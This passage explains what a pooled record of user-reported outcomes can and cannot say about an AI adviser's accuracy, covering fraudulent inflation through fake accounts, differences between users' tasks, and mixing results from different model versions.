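Deliberate fraud is harder to prevent. A company could raise an 80% record to 90% by adding 10,000 invented successes to the 10,000 real outcomes. If each person could submit only ten reports, the company would need 1,000 fake accounts. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could also fabricate an AI's predictions in a lesson, teaching people to rely on the AI whenever the fabricator wanted.

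The users' tasks also have to be similar. Suppose the adviser's hit rate averages 80% but typically differs by ten points from one user to another, because some ask harder questions. The 10,000 outcomes then measure the average as precisely as 6,400 independent ones would. But they are again worth only 16 outcomes as a guide to any one user's hit rate, and the user's own ten bring the total to 26. Sorting the record by type of task makes it a better guide if users with the same type of task get more similar hit rates.

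Finally, all the outcomes have to come from the same model version. If half come from a version that is right 90% of the time and half from a successor that is right 70% of the time, the combined rate of 80% is wrong for both. Recording the version and date with each outcome prevents this, and also lets users notice when a model gets worse. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 69 outcomes, which a thousand people who each check 1.5 answers a week would collect in about eight hours.
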